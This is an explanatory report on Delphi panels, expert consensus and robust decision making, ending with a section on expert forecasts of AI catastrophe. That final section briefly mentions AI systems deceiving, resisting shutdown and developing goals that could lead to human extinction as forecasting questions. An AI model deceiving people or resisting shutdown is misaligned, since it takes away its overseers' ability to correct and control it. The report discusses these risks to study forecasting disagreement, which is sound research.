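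Anonymity removes some of the pressure in a committee, but Bolger and Wright think much of it remains. Panelists may take a colleague's confidence as a sign of status even though it is a weak sign of expertise, and a visible consensus can make the final answer worse if a minority has a valid point. In *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts* (2011), Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues had raised the possibility that Delphi merely induces consensus, and modelled what led forecasters of Australian rules football to change their minds.

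Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, took the same approach in a forecasting experiment that varied the size of the group and the diversity of opinions that people saw. "Virtuous" change means change for the better. People were more likely to change their forecasts in the smallest and largest groups than in those between, but group size had no effect on how much the forecasts improved. The number of revisions in a round is therefore a poor guide to how much a panel has learned.

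### Two experiments on social influence

Studies of the wisdom of crowds appear to conflict. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues put six questions about Swiss geography and crime statistics to 144 students in Zurich. Each student answered every question five times, in a group of twelve. Depending on the question, they saw nothing between answers, the average of the others' answers, or all of the others' answers. When they saw the others' answers or the average, their own answers moved closer together and they grew more confident, but the group's error hardly fell.

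In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017), Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola asked 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. Participants worked in groups of forty and answered three times. In the decentralised groups, everyone saw the average answer of four others and had equal influence. The mean of these groups became more accurate as the answers converged. In the centralised groups, everyone else saw one person's answer. These groups moved towards that answer, which helped only when it brought them closer to the true value.

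The decentralised groups improved because people with accurate first answers tended to revise them less, as Dalkey had found with his holdouts. In a group of twelve, one or two stubborn people with bad estimates could easily cancel out a modest tendency like this. It is easier to detect in groups of forty.

The researchers also measured different things. Becker and colleagues mainly measured how far the average was from the truth, while Lorenz and colleagues also checked whether the truth still lay near the middle of the answers. A panel can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. If the four traffic experts moved halfway to their mean three times in a row, their answers would run from 50.6 to 60.6. The mean would still be 55, so its error would be unchanged, but the range would no longer include the true figure of 50. A council that used the range to decide how many cars to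 plan for would be worse off than after the first round, when the range was very wide but included the true figure.

A Delphi study that returns an equally weighted median to everyone is closer to the decentralised groups than to the centralised ones. It can become more centralised if the organisers keep quoting the same eloquent expert.

### Sackman's critique and the replies

The sharpest criticism of Delphi came from inside RAND, where Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated in principle, and probably in practice. Sackman thought it might have some use for generating ideas informally, but that organisers should otherwise replace it with rigorous questionnaires and work with social scientists trained in psychological measurement.

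Sackman judged Delphi by the professional standards for opinion questionnaires and for experiments on people, and most studies did badly. Organisers seldom said how they had sampled their experts or checked whether the questions produced reliable answers. In the book version, *Delphi Critique*, he also examined whether experts forecast any better than non-experts, and whether anonymity makes people less accountable for what they write. He distrusted the consensus because the procedure rewards people for moving to the middle, and organisers then present the result as a finding.

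Peter Goldschmidt replied in 1975 that many Delphi studies had indeed been poor, but that Sackman had confused bad applications with the method. This is a fair defence of the method in principle, but it left open how accurate a well-run study would be, which researchers could settle only by experiment. Rowe and Wright note that some of the later experiments followed the kind of methodology critics had called for and still drew criticism, because a simplified laboratory Delphi may not test what organisers do in practice.

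Joseph Coates defended Delphi differently in the same year. He thought it was useful for deliberating on questions for which there is no better method, and that Sackman had misunderstood it by treating it as a measuring instrument. Linstone and Turoff (1975), in *The Delphi Method*, similarly define it as a way to structure communication so that a group can deal with a complex problem, and concede that its design is more an art than a science.

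Coates's defence works well for a policy Delphi, which is meant to produce a good set of arguments, but less well for a panel that seeks consensus. If Delphi isn't meant to measure anything, an organiser can't cite the support of sixteen experts out of twenty as evidence that a road charge will work. The experiments since 1974 partly rebut Sackman's criticism of Delphi's accuracy, because they show that feedback improves estimates more often than it harms them. His complaint about consensus still looks sound, at least where a study reports only the last round.

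### The IDEA protocol

If discussion spreads useful information but pressure to agree distorts the answers, organisers can keep the discussion without requiring agreement. Anca Hanea, Mark Burgman and colleagues took this approach in the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which they developed for forecasting and risk assessment.

Each expert first researches the question and makes a private estimate. For a quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and the chance that the true value lies within that range. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's estimates without names and leads a discussion in which the experts compare evidence and resolve any differences in how they interpret the question. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically. The experts do not have to persuade each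 other or agree on a joint answer.

For the road charge, one expert might estimate that it would cut the distance driven by 5 to 25 per cent, most likely 10, and another by 15 to 40 per cent, most likely 30. Discussion might reveal that the first was thinking of the whole urban area and the second only of the centre. Once they had settled on the whole area, the second might lower her estimate to 18 per cent, still above her colleague's because she expects better bus services. The final average would then reflect a real difference of opinion, without the misunderstanding about the area.

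Combined estimates usually give every expert equal weight. Bolger and colleagues mention an alternative, which is to give more weight to experts who have done well on questions with known answers. This should help if the test questions require the same knowledge as the real ones. Otherwise, it gives more weight to people who are good at a different task.

Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the IDEA protocol in 2018 on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as changes in physical and biological conditions that researchers would later measure. They divided 76 participants into eight groups. The groups' combined judgements almost always beat those of individuals, and the second estimates improved on the first. All eight groups used IDEA, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from not requiring consensus. Participants still see each other's estimates before revising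 their own, so some will follow the group, but the organisers have no reason to push them to agree because there is no target for agreement.

### From almanac questions to 2045

There is no known answer against which to check a panel's view of how a city could halve its traffic by 2045. PH Gmünd's *Collective intelligence in Delphi procedures*, an undated project page from a German university of education, says there is still too little evidence that collective intelligence applies to Delphi, although some experiments suggest it does.

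A common objection to the experiments is that they used students. Graefe and Armstrong (2010) discuss this in *Comparing face to face meetings nominal groups Delphi and prediction markets*, along with the objection that factual questions involve a different level of uncertainty from forecasts. In their view, results carry over only if participants get involved in solving the problem, and factual questions tend to interest students. This is reasonable up to a point, because a group can combine information well only if its members have some and make the effort to use it.

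In *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, Dalkey and Brown (1971) asked eight groups of about twenty students and graduates 40 questions about the near future, and could score 32 of them. The spread of the answers was a better guide to accuracy for these predictions than for almanac questions. This suggests that a panel that agrees from the start on a short-range forecast, such as next year's bus fares, may well be right.

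Panelists forecasting 2045 lack a sense of how much they know, which people had for both kinds of question. Feedback improved the students' estimates because that sense led those with better answers to hold on to them more firmly. Traffic engineers develop it by seeing projects open, fill up or fail within a few years, but none has made a series of twenty-year forecasts about driverless cars and found out which were right. Panelists who hold firm on such a question may just be stubborn, in which case further rounds would give their views extra weight for no good reason.

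Experts on the same subject can also share an error. If all twenty wrongly assume that people will keep commuting five days a week, their estimates will all be off in the same direction. Averaging removes errors that differ between experts but not errors they share, and a narrow range would make the mistaken estimates look reliable. An outsider who questions the assumption would help more than another round with the same twenty experts.

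The findings on conformity probably apply better to questions about distant futures, because people don't need to know the truth to follow the group. In a real Delphi study on farm and forestry policy, panelists changed their minds in response to the majority's position, while those representing interest groups tended to keep their views. Organisers should therefore expect the range of answers to narrow even if panelists have learned nothing.

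Predictions about the effects of measures are also hard to check. Suppose the city introduces a road charge and traffic falls by 20 per cent. The expert who predicted 20 looks right, but petrol may have doubled in price that year, and no one can observe the same city in the same year without the charge. If the city doesn't build new tram lines, no one can score the predictions of their effect. Measures meant to prevent something bad are even harder to judge. If a feared collapse of the bus network never happens, the measure may have worked, or the network may never have been in danger.

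A trial closure or a comparison with similar cities can supply some of the missing evidence. The organisers can also ask for short-term forecasts, such as the change in traffic during the first year of a charge, and see which experts did well before combining the longer-term estimates. This tests the first part of each expert's reasoning, but not an assumption that matters only later, for example that drivers who give up their cars in 2030 will still be willing to do without them in 2045.

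## Choosing measures when the futures differ

A council has to decide what to build and what to charge for now, before it can know which of its experts is right about 2045. Even if agreement made the panel more accurate, the council might not need an agreed forecast, because an accurate forecast could still make no difference to the choice.

### Does a decision need one agreed future?

People who want consensus argue that a spread of futures leaves the decision-maker with nothing to act on. If a panel describes one 2045 full of driverless taxis and another in which most people live near a tram stop, the council can hardly build for both and may carry on as before. Something like this happened in New Zealand. Stephenson and colleagues report that the transport ministry's scenario exercises showed great uncertainty about fuel costs and new technology, while the government's funding priority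 remained large motorway projects. The government might have ignored a consensus too, but the case shows that presenting a range of futures isn't enough to change a budget.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, want planners to consider many futures, yet they accept much of this objection. They argue that Foresight exercises, in which officials, business people and scientists discuss long-term trends, always sacrifice either practical recommendations or recognition of deep uncertainty for the sake of the other. (Deep uncertainty means that the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the causal model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes.) They add that scenario planning has no systematic way to compare policies.

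Lempert and colleagues think that Delphi panels are often good at finding plausible paths into the future, but that it is a mistake to press them to agree on the likeliest one. In 1964, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer published a Delphi study with eight specific projections for the year 2000, and Lempert and colleagues count seven as wrong. The panel expected a world population of 5.1 billion, about a billion too low, as well as mines on the Moon and a universal language. A wider set of projections might also have missed what happened, so the failure is better evidence against relying on one forecast than for any particular alternative.

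Groups that disagree about the future can look for agreement on measures instead. Lempert and Schlesinger (2001), in *Climate-change Strategy Needs to Be Robust*, argue that a climate policy has to be acceptable to groups with very different estimates of how likely each future is. Such groups may be able to agree on a robust measure, which does acceptably well across many futures but may be best in none.

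### Three measures in three futures

Suppose the city's experts describe three versions of 2045. In one, people have moved back towards the centre and travel along a few busy routes. In another, the suburbs have kept spreading. In the third, driverless taxis are cheap and widespread. The council is considering a tram network (A), a charge for every kilometre driven (B) and a rule that driverless taxis must carry several passengers at once (C). The invented scores below show how well each measure would limit traffic (higher is better).

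The figures in brackets are regrets. A measure's regret in a given future is the best score available in that future minus the measure's own score. This is what the council would lose by choosing that measure.

| Measure | Compact city | Spreading suburbs | Cheap driverless taxis | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tram network | 9 (0) | 2 (4) | 1 (8) | 8 |
| B: charge per kilometre | 6 (3) | 6 (0) | 5 (4) | 4 |
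| C: shared-taxi rule | 1 (8) | 3 (3) | 9 (0) | 8 |

The charge has the smallest maximum regret. With it, the council will be at most 4 points worse off than if it had known the future, compared with at most 8 points for either of the other measures. The council can calculate this without estimating how likely each future is.

If the experts are willing to give probabilities, the table also shows how much they need to agree. Let p be the probability of the compact city, and suppose that the other two futures are equally likely, so that each has a probability of (1 − p)/2. The expected scores are then:

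- A: 9p + 1.5(1 − p) = 1.5 + 7.5p
- B: 6p + 5.5(1 − p) = 5.5 + 0.5p
- C: p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 5p

Trams have a higher expected score than the charge when 1.5 + 7.5p is greater than 5.5 + 0.5p, that is, when p is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. The taxi rule has a higher expected score than the charge only if p is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Between these limits, the charge has the highest expected score.

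An expert who gives the compact city a 15 per cent chance and one who gives it 50 per cent can therefore both recommend the charge. Three more rounds spent settling on 30 per cent wouldn't change the council's decision. If one said 30 per cent and the other 80, they would recommend different measures, but they would only need to agree on whether the chance is above or below 57 per cent.

### Robust decision making

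Real decisions involve far more than three futures. Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed robust decision making to handle them by computer. The method grew partly out of an argument at RAND in the 1980s about detailed combat simulations. When British ships set sail for the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying the simulations were for insight, not prediction. In robust decision making, analysts use a model that may be unable to predict the future to find the conditions under which a plan would fail.

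For the city, it would work as follows:

1. The council, its experts and the people affected list their goals, the available measures and the uncertainties outside the council's control. They also set out how these are connected, usually as a computer model.
2. Analysts run the model many times. Each run shows how one proposed plan performs in one plausible future. Lempert and colleagues recommend anything from hundreds to millions of runs.
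3. A statistical search looks for a short description of the runs in which a plan fails. It might find that the charge misses its target mainly when a taxi ride costs less than a bus ticket and most people still commute.
4. The participants compare the plans' strengths and weaknesses, for example by asking how likely the cheap taxis would have to be before another plan became the better choice.
5. They revise the plans to deal with the failures and run the model again.

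RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes the method as a cycle of four steps, repeated until the participants settle on a plan.

The revised plan is often adaptive, meaning that it sets out actions to take now, signposts to watch, and actions to take if a signpost appears. The city could introduce the charge, count driverless taxi trips every year, and prepare the shared-taxi rule in case these trips pass 5 per cent of all trips.

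In an early use of the method, published in 2000, David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared four climate policies: no action, a carbon tax, subsidies for low-emission technology, and both together. Their model had thirty uncertain inputs, including the future cost of solar power and how quickly news of a technology spreads among its potential users. They required the model to reproduce the previous fifty years of economic growth and energy use, then used a search algorithm to find futures that were as different as possible, which yielded 1,611. The combination of tax and subsidies was robust whether they looked for low regret across many futures or minimised the largest regret. People who disagreed about how costly climate change would be could therefore have agreed on the combination. But all the futures came from the same model, so an error in its structure could have affected them all.

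Lempert and colleagues later applied the method to sustainable development over the twenty-first century. None of the fixed strategies they tried was robust. They settled on an adaptive strategy, which they called Safety Valve, and then separately examined the futures in which even that did badly. RAND experts stood in for the stakeholders, who might have been harder to satisfy.

Real parties with competing interests have used the method too. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* describes how seven American states worked together on managing the Colorado River's water. The analysts worked out the best set of actions for each of many futures and counted how often each action appeared. The plan starts with the actions that appear in most of the sets and leaves the others until it is clearer which future is arriving, so the states did not have to agree first on how much rain would fall.

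A Delphi panel can contribute to the first two steps by supplying the uncertainties, the candidate measures and the range of values each uncertainty could take. For this, the organisers need the extremes as much as the median. *Determining the effectiveness of the Delphi method for quantifying the drivers* (Yang, 2013) describes a different approach, used by the Centre for Workforce Intelligence, a British agency that planned staffing for health and social care, where training a doctor can take more than ten years. The agency wrote several scenarios and asked a Delphi panel to estimate the uncertain quantities in each. After two or three rounds, it fed the panel's median into a model of supply and demand, then tested policies across all the scenarios to find the most robust.

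The agency thus kept a range across scenarios but used a single figure within each. This is sensible if the panel mostly agrees once it knows which scenario to assume. If the panel splits into two camps, the median may fall between them, and the agency would then not test its policies against either outcome its experts foresee. Running the model with a figure from each camp would take little extra work. Yang, who interviewed eight of the agency's staff, also found that speculative and misunderstood questions had made the panel's consensus less credible.

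In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) still presents the method as a way to make better decisions without better predictions.

### Policy packages for several end states

Robust decision making deals with futures that the council can't choose. In backcasting, people may also want different end states. Backcasting studies of transport have traditionally worked back from a single vision. In *Pluralistic backcasting* (2014), Anu Tuominen and colleagues use a Delphi study to help produce several visions, each with its own package of policies.

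Järvi, Tuominen and colleagues (2015), in *A transport policy tool for reduction of CO2 emissions in Finland*, explain how they did this for the Finnish transport ministry. The government wanted to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 80 per cent from their 1990 level by 2050. About thirty experts filled in two questionnaires, with an interview in between, and high-school students wrote essays about the future to add less conventional ideas. The researchers clustered the experts' numbers theme by theme, so one person's answers on the economy and on vehicles could end up in different clusters. They then combined the clusters and the written material into eight visions, none of which represented any one expert's thinking.

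A steering group of policymakers and researchers picked two of the eight for full analysis. In "Urban Beat", people live in compact cities, use a lot of information technology and have largely moved from cars to trains, walking and cycling. In "Cornucopia", the economy has grown substantially and radical new technology has cut emissions. The team listed 25 policy areas, and experts from ministries and research institutes spent a half-day workshop working out which measures would reinforce or obstruct each other. A city toll and higher parking charges, for example, work well together.

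The team then added measures one at a time, starting with the most effective, and calculated how far each package would reduce emissions:

| | Urban Beat | Cornucopia |
|---|---|---|
| Most urgent measures | Land-use planning; smaller tax allowances for driving to work | More efficient lorries; higher fuel taxes; emission standards |
| Share of the cut due to technology | About 40% | About 75% |
| 60% cut (the EU target) | Reached | Reached |
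| 80% cut (the national target) | Very nearly reached, with strong measures | Reached, with strong measures |

A government that can't choose between these visions could start with measures that help in both, such as cleaner vehicles, since technology accounts for a large part of the reduction in each. But the most urgent measures differ between the visions, and the workshop concluded that most measures had to start as soon as possible. A government that introduced only the shared ones would therefore fall behind on both visions. While it decided, it could still start some of the cheaper measures that only one vision needs, such as changing the tax allowance.

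Järvi and colleagues did not estimate the cost of the packages, and they admit that both visions might require unrealistic investment. The steering group had deliberately chosen two visions far from business as usual. The researchers would have liked to see packages for the visions with slow or no growth. A measure that works in both of the rich futures may be unaffordable in a poor one.

A measure that appears in several packages is not necessarily robust, because each Finnish package had to work only in its own vision. A package designed for Urban Beat might fail if people insisted on living in the suburbs, and the exercise would not have revealed this. Organisers could look for such failures by testing every package against every set of outside conditions, as in robust decision making. A measure that passed would be useful whichever end state the city wanted and whichever future it got,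 though few measures may pass.

### When a consensus is worth having

The city's table can also show what knowledge of the future would be worth. If the three futures are equally likely, the charge has an expected score of about 5.7. If the council knew which future was coming, it would choose the best measure for that future and average 8. Reliable knowledge is therefore worth up to 2.3 points, which may justify paying for a trial, a survey or another round with the panel.

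Suppose the panel agrees that the compact city has a 90 per cent chance, with the rest shared equally between the other futures. The expected score is then 8.25 for trams and 5.95 for the charge, so if the panel is right, building trams gains the city 2.3 points. If the compact city's true chance is only 20 per cent, trams have an expected score of 3 and the charge 5.6, so following the panel loses the city 2.6 points. The council should build trams if it thinks the panel has more than a 53 per cent chance of being right.

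That threshold is low, and a consensus based on good evidence should exceed it. If the city does become compact, the council loses 3 points by making the robust choice and introducing the charge. It would be foolish to keep accepting that loss when the experts know what is coming. But the calculation gives no weight to agreement itself. If the panel converged because its members were following the median, the council has no more reason to believe the 90 per cent figure than it had after the first round.

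Consensus is also more valuable when the council can't adapt. If the trams could be ready within two years, the council could introduce the charge and wait to see how the city developed. But a tram network takes much longer, as do land-use changes like those in Geurs and van Wee's Dutch study. By the time a signpost appears, it may be too late to respond. The council then has to commit early, so it benefits more from anything the experts can establish about the future. It can sometimes delay that commitment at little expense, for instance by keeping a strip of land free for tracks.

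### Where robust choices go wrong

A measure that helps in one future can do harm in another. Removing parking spaces from the centre would probably reduce traffic in a compact city. In the city of driverless taxis, empty cars with nowhere to stop might circle the streets and increase traffic. If the organisers had asked only which measures are useful in at least one future, they would have included this one. They also need to ask about side effects in every future, and to attach a condition to any measure that could backfire.

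A compromise can also score poorly in every future. If the charge in the table were replaced with a publicity campaign that scores 3 in all three futures, the campaign's largest regret would be 6. That is still lower than the 8 for trams or the taxi rule, so a council that minimised its maximum regret would choose the campaign. But if the futures are equally likely, the campaign has a lower expected score than either of the other measures (3, against 4 and 4.3). If the city needs a score of at least 5 to halve its traffic, the campaign would fail in all three futures, while trams and the taxi rule would each have some chance of success. Organisers can guard against this by setting a minimum score for a measure to count as robust.

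The result also depends on which futures the organisers list. If they leave the compact city out of the original table, the largest regret is 8 for trams, 4 for the charge and 3 for the taxi rule. The recommendation changes from the charge to the taxi rule, although neither measure has changed. Someone who wanted the taxi rule could get it recommended by persuading the organisers that nobody will move back to the centre.

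Adding a measure can have a similar effect. Suppose someone proposes a publicly owned fleet of driverless taxis that scores 0 in the first two futures and 14 in the third. The largest regret is now 13 for trams, 9 for the charge, 8 for the taxi rule and 9 for the fleet. The council would switch from the charge to the taxi rule because of a proposal that it then rejects. Many theorists consider this a serious flaw in the regret rule. Choosing the measure with the best lowest score avoids this flaw and would favour the charge with or without the fleet, but that choice depends only on each measure's worst outcome. No single criterion is best for every decision, so it makes sense to try several and see whether the recommendation stays the same.

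To avoid missing futures, Lempert and colleagues recommend as diverse a set as possible. They would rather include some impossible futures than leave out an important one, since participants can remove implausible ones later. They criticise ordinary scenario planning because any choice of three or four futures is ultimately arbitrary. Using many futures helps, but a million runs of one model can share a mistaken assumption, just as twenty experts can. A varied panel is useful because someone may question that assumption.

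Finally, people may dispute the scores. The table assumes that everyone wants less traffic and values it equally. A haulage operator who would have to pay the charge might score it much lower. Lempert and colleagues therefore assess strategies against the parties' different values as well as across different futures. Sometimes no measure does well by everyone's values, and the council then has to decide whose interests come first.

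### What consensus left out of climate assessment

The 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, is the best-known case of a consensus that omitted something important. It projected that sea levels would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because the models of the time could not represent it and the scientists could not agree on a figure. The report mentioned the omission, but a reader who took only the headline range would have missed the possibility of a higher rise, which mattered most for building sea walls. The previous report had given an upper figure of 88 centimetres for a slightly different period, so the danger could even seem to have shrunk.

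Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and colleagues criticised the emphasis on consensus in climate assessments in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007). They accepted that consensus had been valuable when governments needed to know whether scientists agreed that the climate was changing, but argued that by 2007 governments had more need of a full account of the uncertainty. Emphasising consensus draws attention to the expected outcome, and the published numbers then become fixed in policymakers' minds. They wanted future assessments to give more weight to less likely but more harmful possibilities, including those the models left out.

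Consensus may also have limited the IPCC's scenarios. Its special report on emissions used six models to produce 40 scenarios covering a wide range of emissions, but Lempert and colleagues note that, as a UN consensus report, it contained no deeply unpleasant futures. The Global Scenarios Group, an independent group of scholars, included one in which society collapses into poor and warring tribes. Such a future may be very unlikely, but a plan that nobody has tested against a bad future may fail if one occurs.

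The IPCC had a reasonable defence, since an invented figure for the ice sheets would have looked more reliable than it was. The 2021 report handled the problem better. It gave a likely range and stated separately that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. A council can use both statements. It might build a sea wall for the likely range, with foundations strong enough to carry a higher one.

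### Advice that keeps the disagreement

Granger Morgan, a specialist in risk analysis, argues in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* (2014) that analysts should not combine answers from experts who have very different models of how the world works, particularly if the answers are inputs to a nonlinear model. They should run the analysis separately with each expert's view and see whether the difference matters to the decision.

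Averaging experts' forecasts before working out their consequences can hide a problem that one of them predicts. Suppose the city's roads flow freely up to 50,000 cars a day, and every further thousand adds two minutes to a journey. One expert expects 40,000 cars and another 60,000. The average forecast is 50,000, which implies no delay. But if the analyst first works out the delay for each forecast, the results are zero and 20 minutes, an average of 10 minutes.

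Morgan and his colleagues found in the 1980s that analysing experts' views separately can also show which disagreements are unimportant. They studied the health effects of sulphur pollution from coal-fired power stations, combining the views of different atmospheric scientists with those of different health experts. Disagreement among the health experts affected the result much more than disagreement among the atmospheric scientists, so a panel would have gained little by spending its rounds reconciling the atmospheric scientists.

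Andy Stirling, a British researcher on science policy, goes further in *Keep it complex* (2010). He thinks scientific advice should be "plural and conditional", setting out several reasonable answers and the assumptions behind each. He cites a survey of 63 peer-reviewed studies on the risks of different energy technologies. Individual studies gave fairly narrow ranges, but together they gave policymakers no clear answer, so anyone who read only one would have been confident without good reason.

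For the city, plural and conditional advice might be to introduce a charge unless the council is fairly sure that people will move back to the centre, in which case it should build trams. This is little longer than a plain recommendation, and it shows the council which assumption to check. A politician could abuse such advice by picking the condition that suits her, but she could also use a consensus to present a political choice as a scientific finding. Stirling regards the second abuse as one reason why single answers are so popular.

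Disagreement among advisers doesn't have to prevent a decision either. The nine members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee vote on the interest rate, and the Bank publishes each member's vote but still sets one rate. This works because the committee has a rule for deciding. A Delphi panel usually doesn't have the authority to adopt such a rule, but the council does.

### How readers respond to disagreement

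Experiments suggest that readers often react badly to a spread of outcomes, which would weaken the case for reporting one. Michael Smithson found in *Conflict Aversion* (1999) that people would rather hear from two experts who agree on a vague answer than from two who give precise but conflicting ones, and that they tend to find the conflicting experts less credible. This happens even when both pairs provide much the same information, for example when one pair agrees on a range of 10 to 30 per cent and, in the other, one expert says 10 per cent and the other says 30.

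In *Is imprecise knowledge better than conflicting expertise?* (2011), Laure Cabantous, Denis Hilton and colleagues asked American insurers to price several risks. Even these professionals charged more when the probability of a loss was uncertain than when they knew it. For floods and hurricanes, they tended to charge more if experts disagreed about the probability than if the experts agreed on a range. The pattern was reversed for house fires, so disagreement doesn't always worry people more than an imprecise estimate.

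Disagreement can also reduce support for acting at all. In a survey experiment by Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen, *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (2014), even modest dissent among scientists made Americans less willing to support a policy. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020), Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that reports of expert disagreement tended to have negative effects on readers, while technical uncertainty, such as a margin of error, tended to have positive effects or none.

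Organisers can honestly present a split panel as agreeing on a range if the experts accept the whole range as plausible. But if ten are sure that a charge would cut traffic by 5 per cent and ten are sure of 30, reporting a range would misrepresent them all. It would also leave out why the two groups disagree, which is the most useful thing the panel could tell the council.

Consensus does less to prompt action than its advocates hope. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues studied more than 10,000 participants and told some of them how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Those participants estimated the agreement more accurately and became slightly more convinced and worried, but no more supportive of public action. Climate scientists do agree on this question,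 so the experiment can't justify manufacturing agreement where there is none.

The way organisers describe uncertainty may matter as much as the uncertainty itself. In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), Lauren Howe, Bo MacInnis and colleagues gave a representative sample of Americans different versions of a sea-level rise forecast. People trusted the scientists more when the forecast included a best and a worst case. Adding only a worst case did not have this effect, and the gain vanished when the scientists also said that unpredictable storm surges made it impossible to quantify the full effects. Readers apparently welcome uncertainty that has limits, which is a problem for anyone describing a future whose limits are unknown.

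Most of these experiments measured how members of the public reacted to a short message, usually about the climate. A councillor who has weeks to read a report and can question the experts may respond quite differently. She also has to choose between measures, which few participants had to do. A better test would give some councils a single recommendation and others the same panel's conditional advice, and compare their decisions.

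## What panels on advanced AI agreed and disagreed on

After eight weeks of discussion in 2023, one group of eleven people still put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 20 per cent, while another group of eleven put it at 0.12 per cent. Other panels have reported broad agreement, for example on who is most exposed to AI's risks and whether companies should regulate themselves. Some of this agreement is well supported, but some depends on how the organisers counted the answers.

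### How far apart the estimates are

Estimates of AI risk can look further apart than they are, because they often refer to different events and dates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about harm over the five years to 2030. One of the 24 risks was AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. The experts who rated it put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5 per cent on average. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy or privacy.

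Saeri and colleagues compare their results with those of forecasting tournaments. Tournament participants put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 per cent, but for them a catastrophe meant around 800 million deaths. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent. The institute also ran the smaller exercise with two opposing groups, which provides the last two rows of this table.

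| Event | Period | Estimate | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm from dangerous AI capabilities | To 2030 | 21.5% | Experts on that risk (mean), late 2025 |
| About 800 million deaths | To 2030 | 0.01–0.35% | Participants in forecasting tournaments |
| Human extinction caused by AI | This century | About 3% | Forecasters in the Persuasion Tournament |
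| Extinction or permanent collapse caused by AI | To 2100 | 0.12% and 20% | Sceptical and worried groups (medians), 2023 |
| Extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being caused by AI | Next thousand years | 30% and 40% | The same two groups |

The first two estimates differ by a factor of at least sixty, but one person could consistently give both, because a wave of cyberattacks might cost $100 billion without killing anyone. The fourth row shows a real disagreement, because both groups answered the same question at the same time. When the organisers asked the same two groups about a wider range of bad outcomes over a much longer period, their estimates differed by only ten percentage points.

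### Eight weeks of argument

The exercise with the two groups was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why they do and what evidence would change their minds. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) and two experts on the subject. The worried group's members were all subject experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

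Participants read background material, forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. A collapse counted only if, for at least a million years, the human population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

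The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. This narrowed the gap by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, but many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, which they could have learned outside the exercise.

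Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap either, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The organisers also tested whether the groups disagreed because they expected different things to happen soon. They asked participants for "cruxes", questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, would find that they could act autonomously, including by resisting shutdown. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to an average of 21.5.

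Learning how a crux turns out can even drive people further apart. The organisers describe a worried participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent and gives her crux a 20 per cent chance of coming true. Her estimate would fall to 6.2 per cent if it did and rise to 29.7 per cent if it didn't. Her beliefs are consistent, because these two figures average 25 per cent when weighted by their chances. The organisers also describe a sceptic who starts at 1 per cent and would move to 3.37 per cent if his crux came true and to 0.41 per cent otherwise. Suppose both have the same crux in mind. The 24-point gap between them would shrink to less than 3 points if it came true, but would grow to 29 points if it didn't, which the worried participant considers 80 per cent likely.

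Most of the disagreement was about the longer term. The groups disagreed about when AI would far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for them to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These expectations reflected more general beliefs. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) similarly traces disputes over whether AI will transform society to assumptions about history and technological change more than to technical facts.

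The remaining gap may matter less to a government than its size suggests. One sceptic regarded a 1 per cent risk as high, and another thought that a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same response as a 25 per cent chance. Both could support many of the same precautions as the worried group. They might disagree with that group about a very expensive measure, such as halting AI development for several years, if it seemed worth the cost only at risks above, say, 5 per cent.

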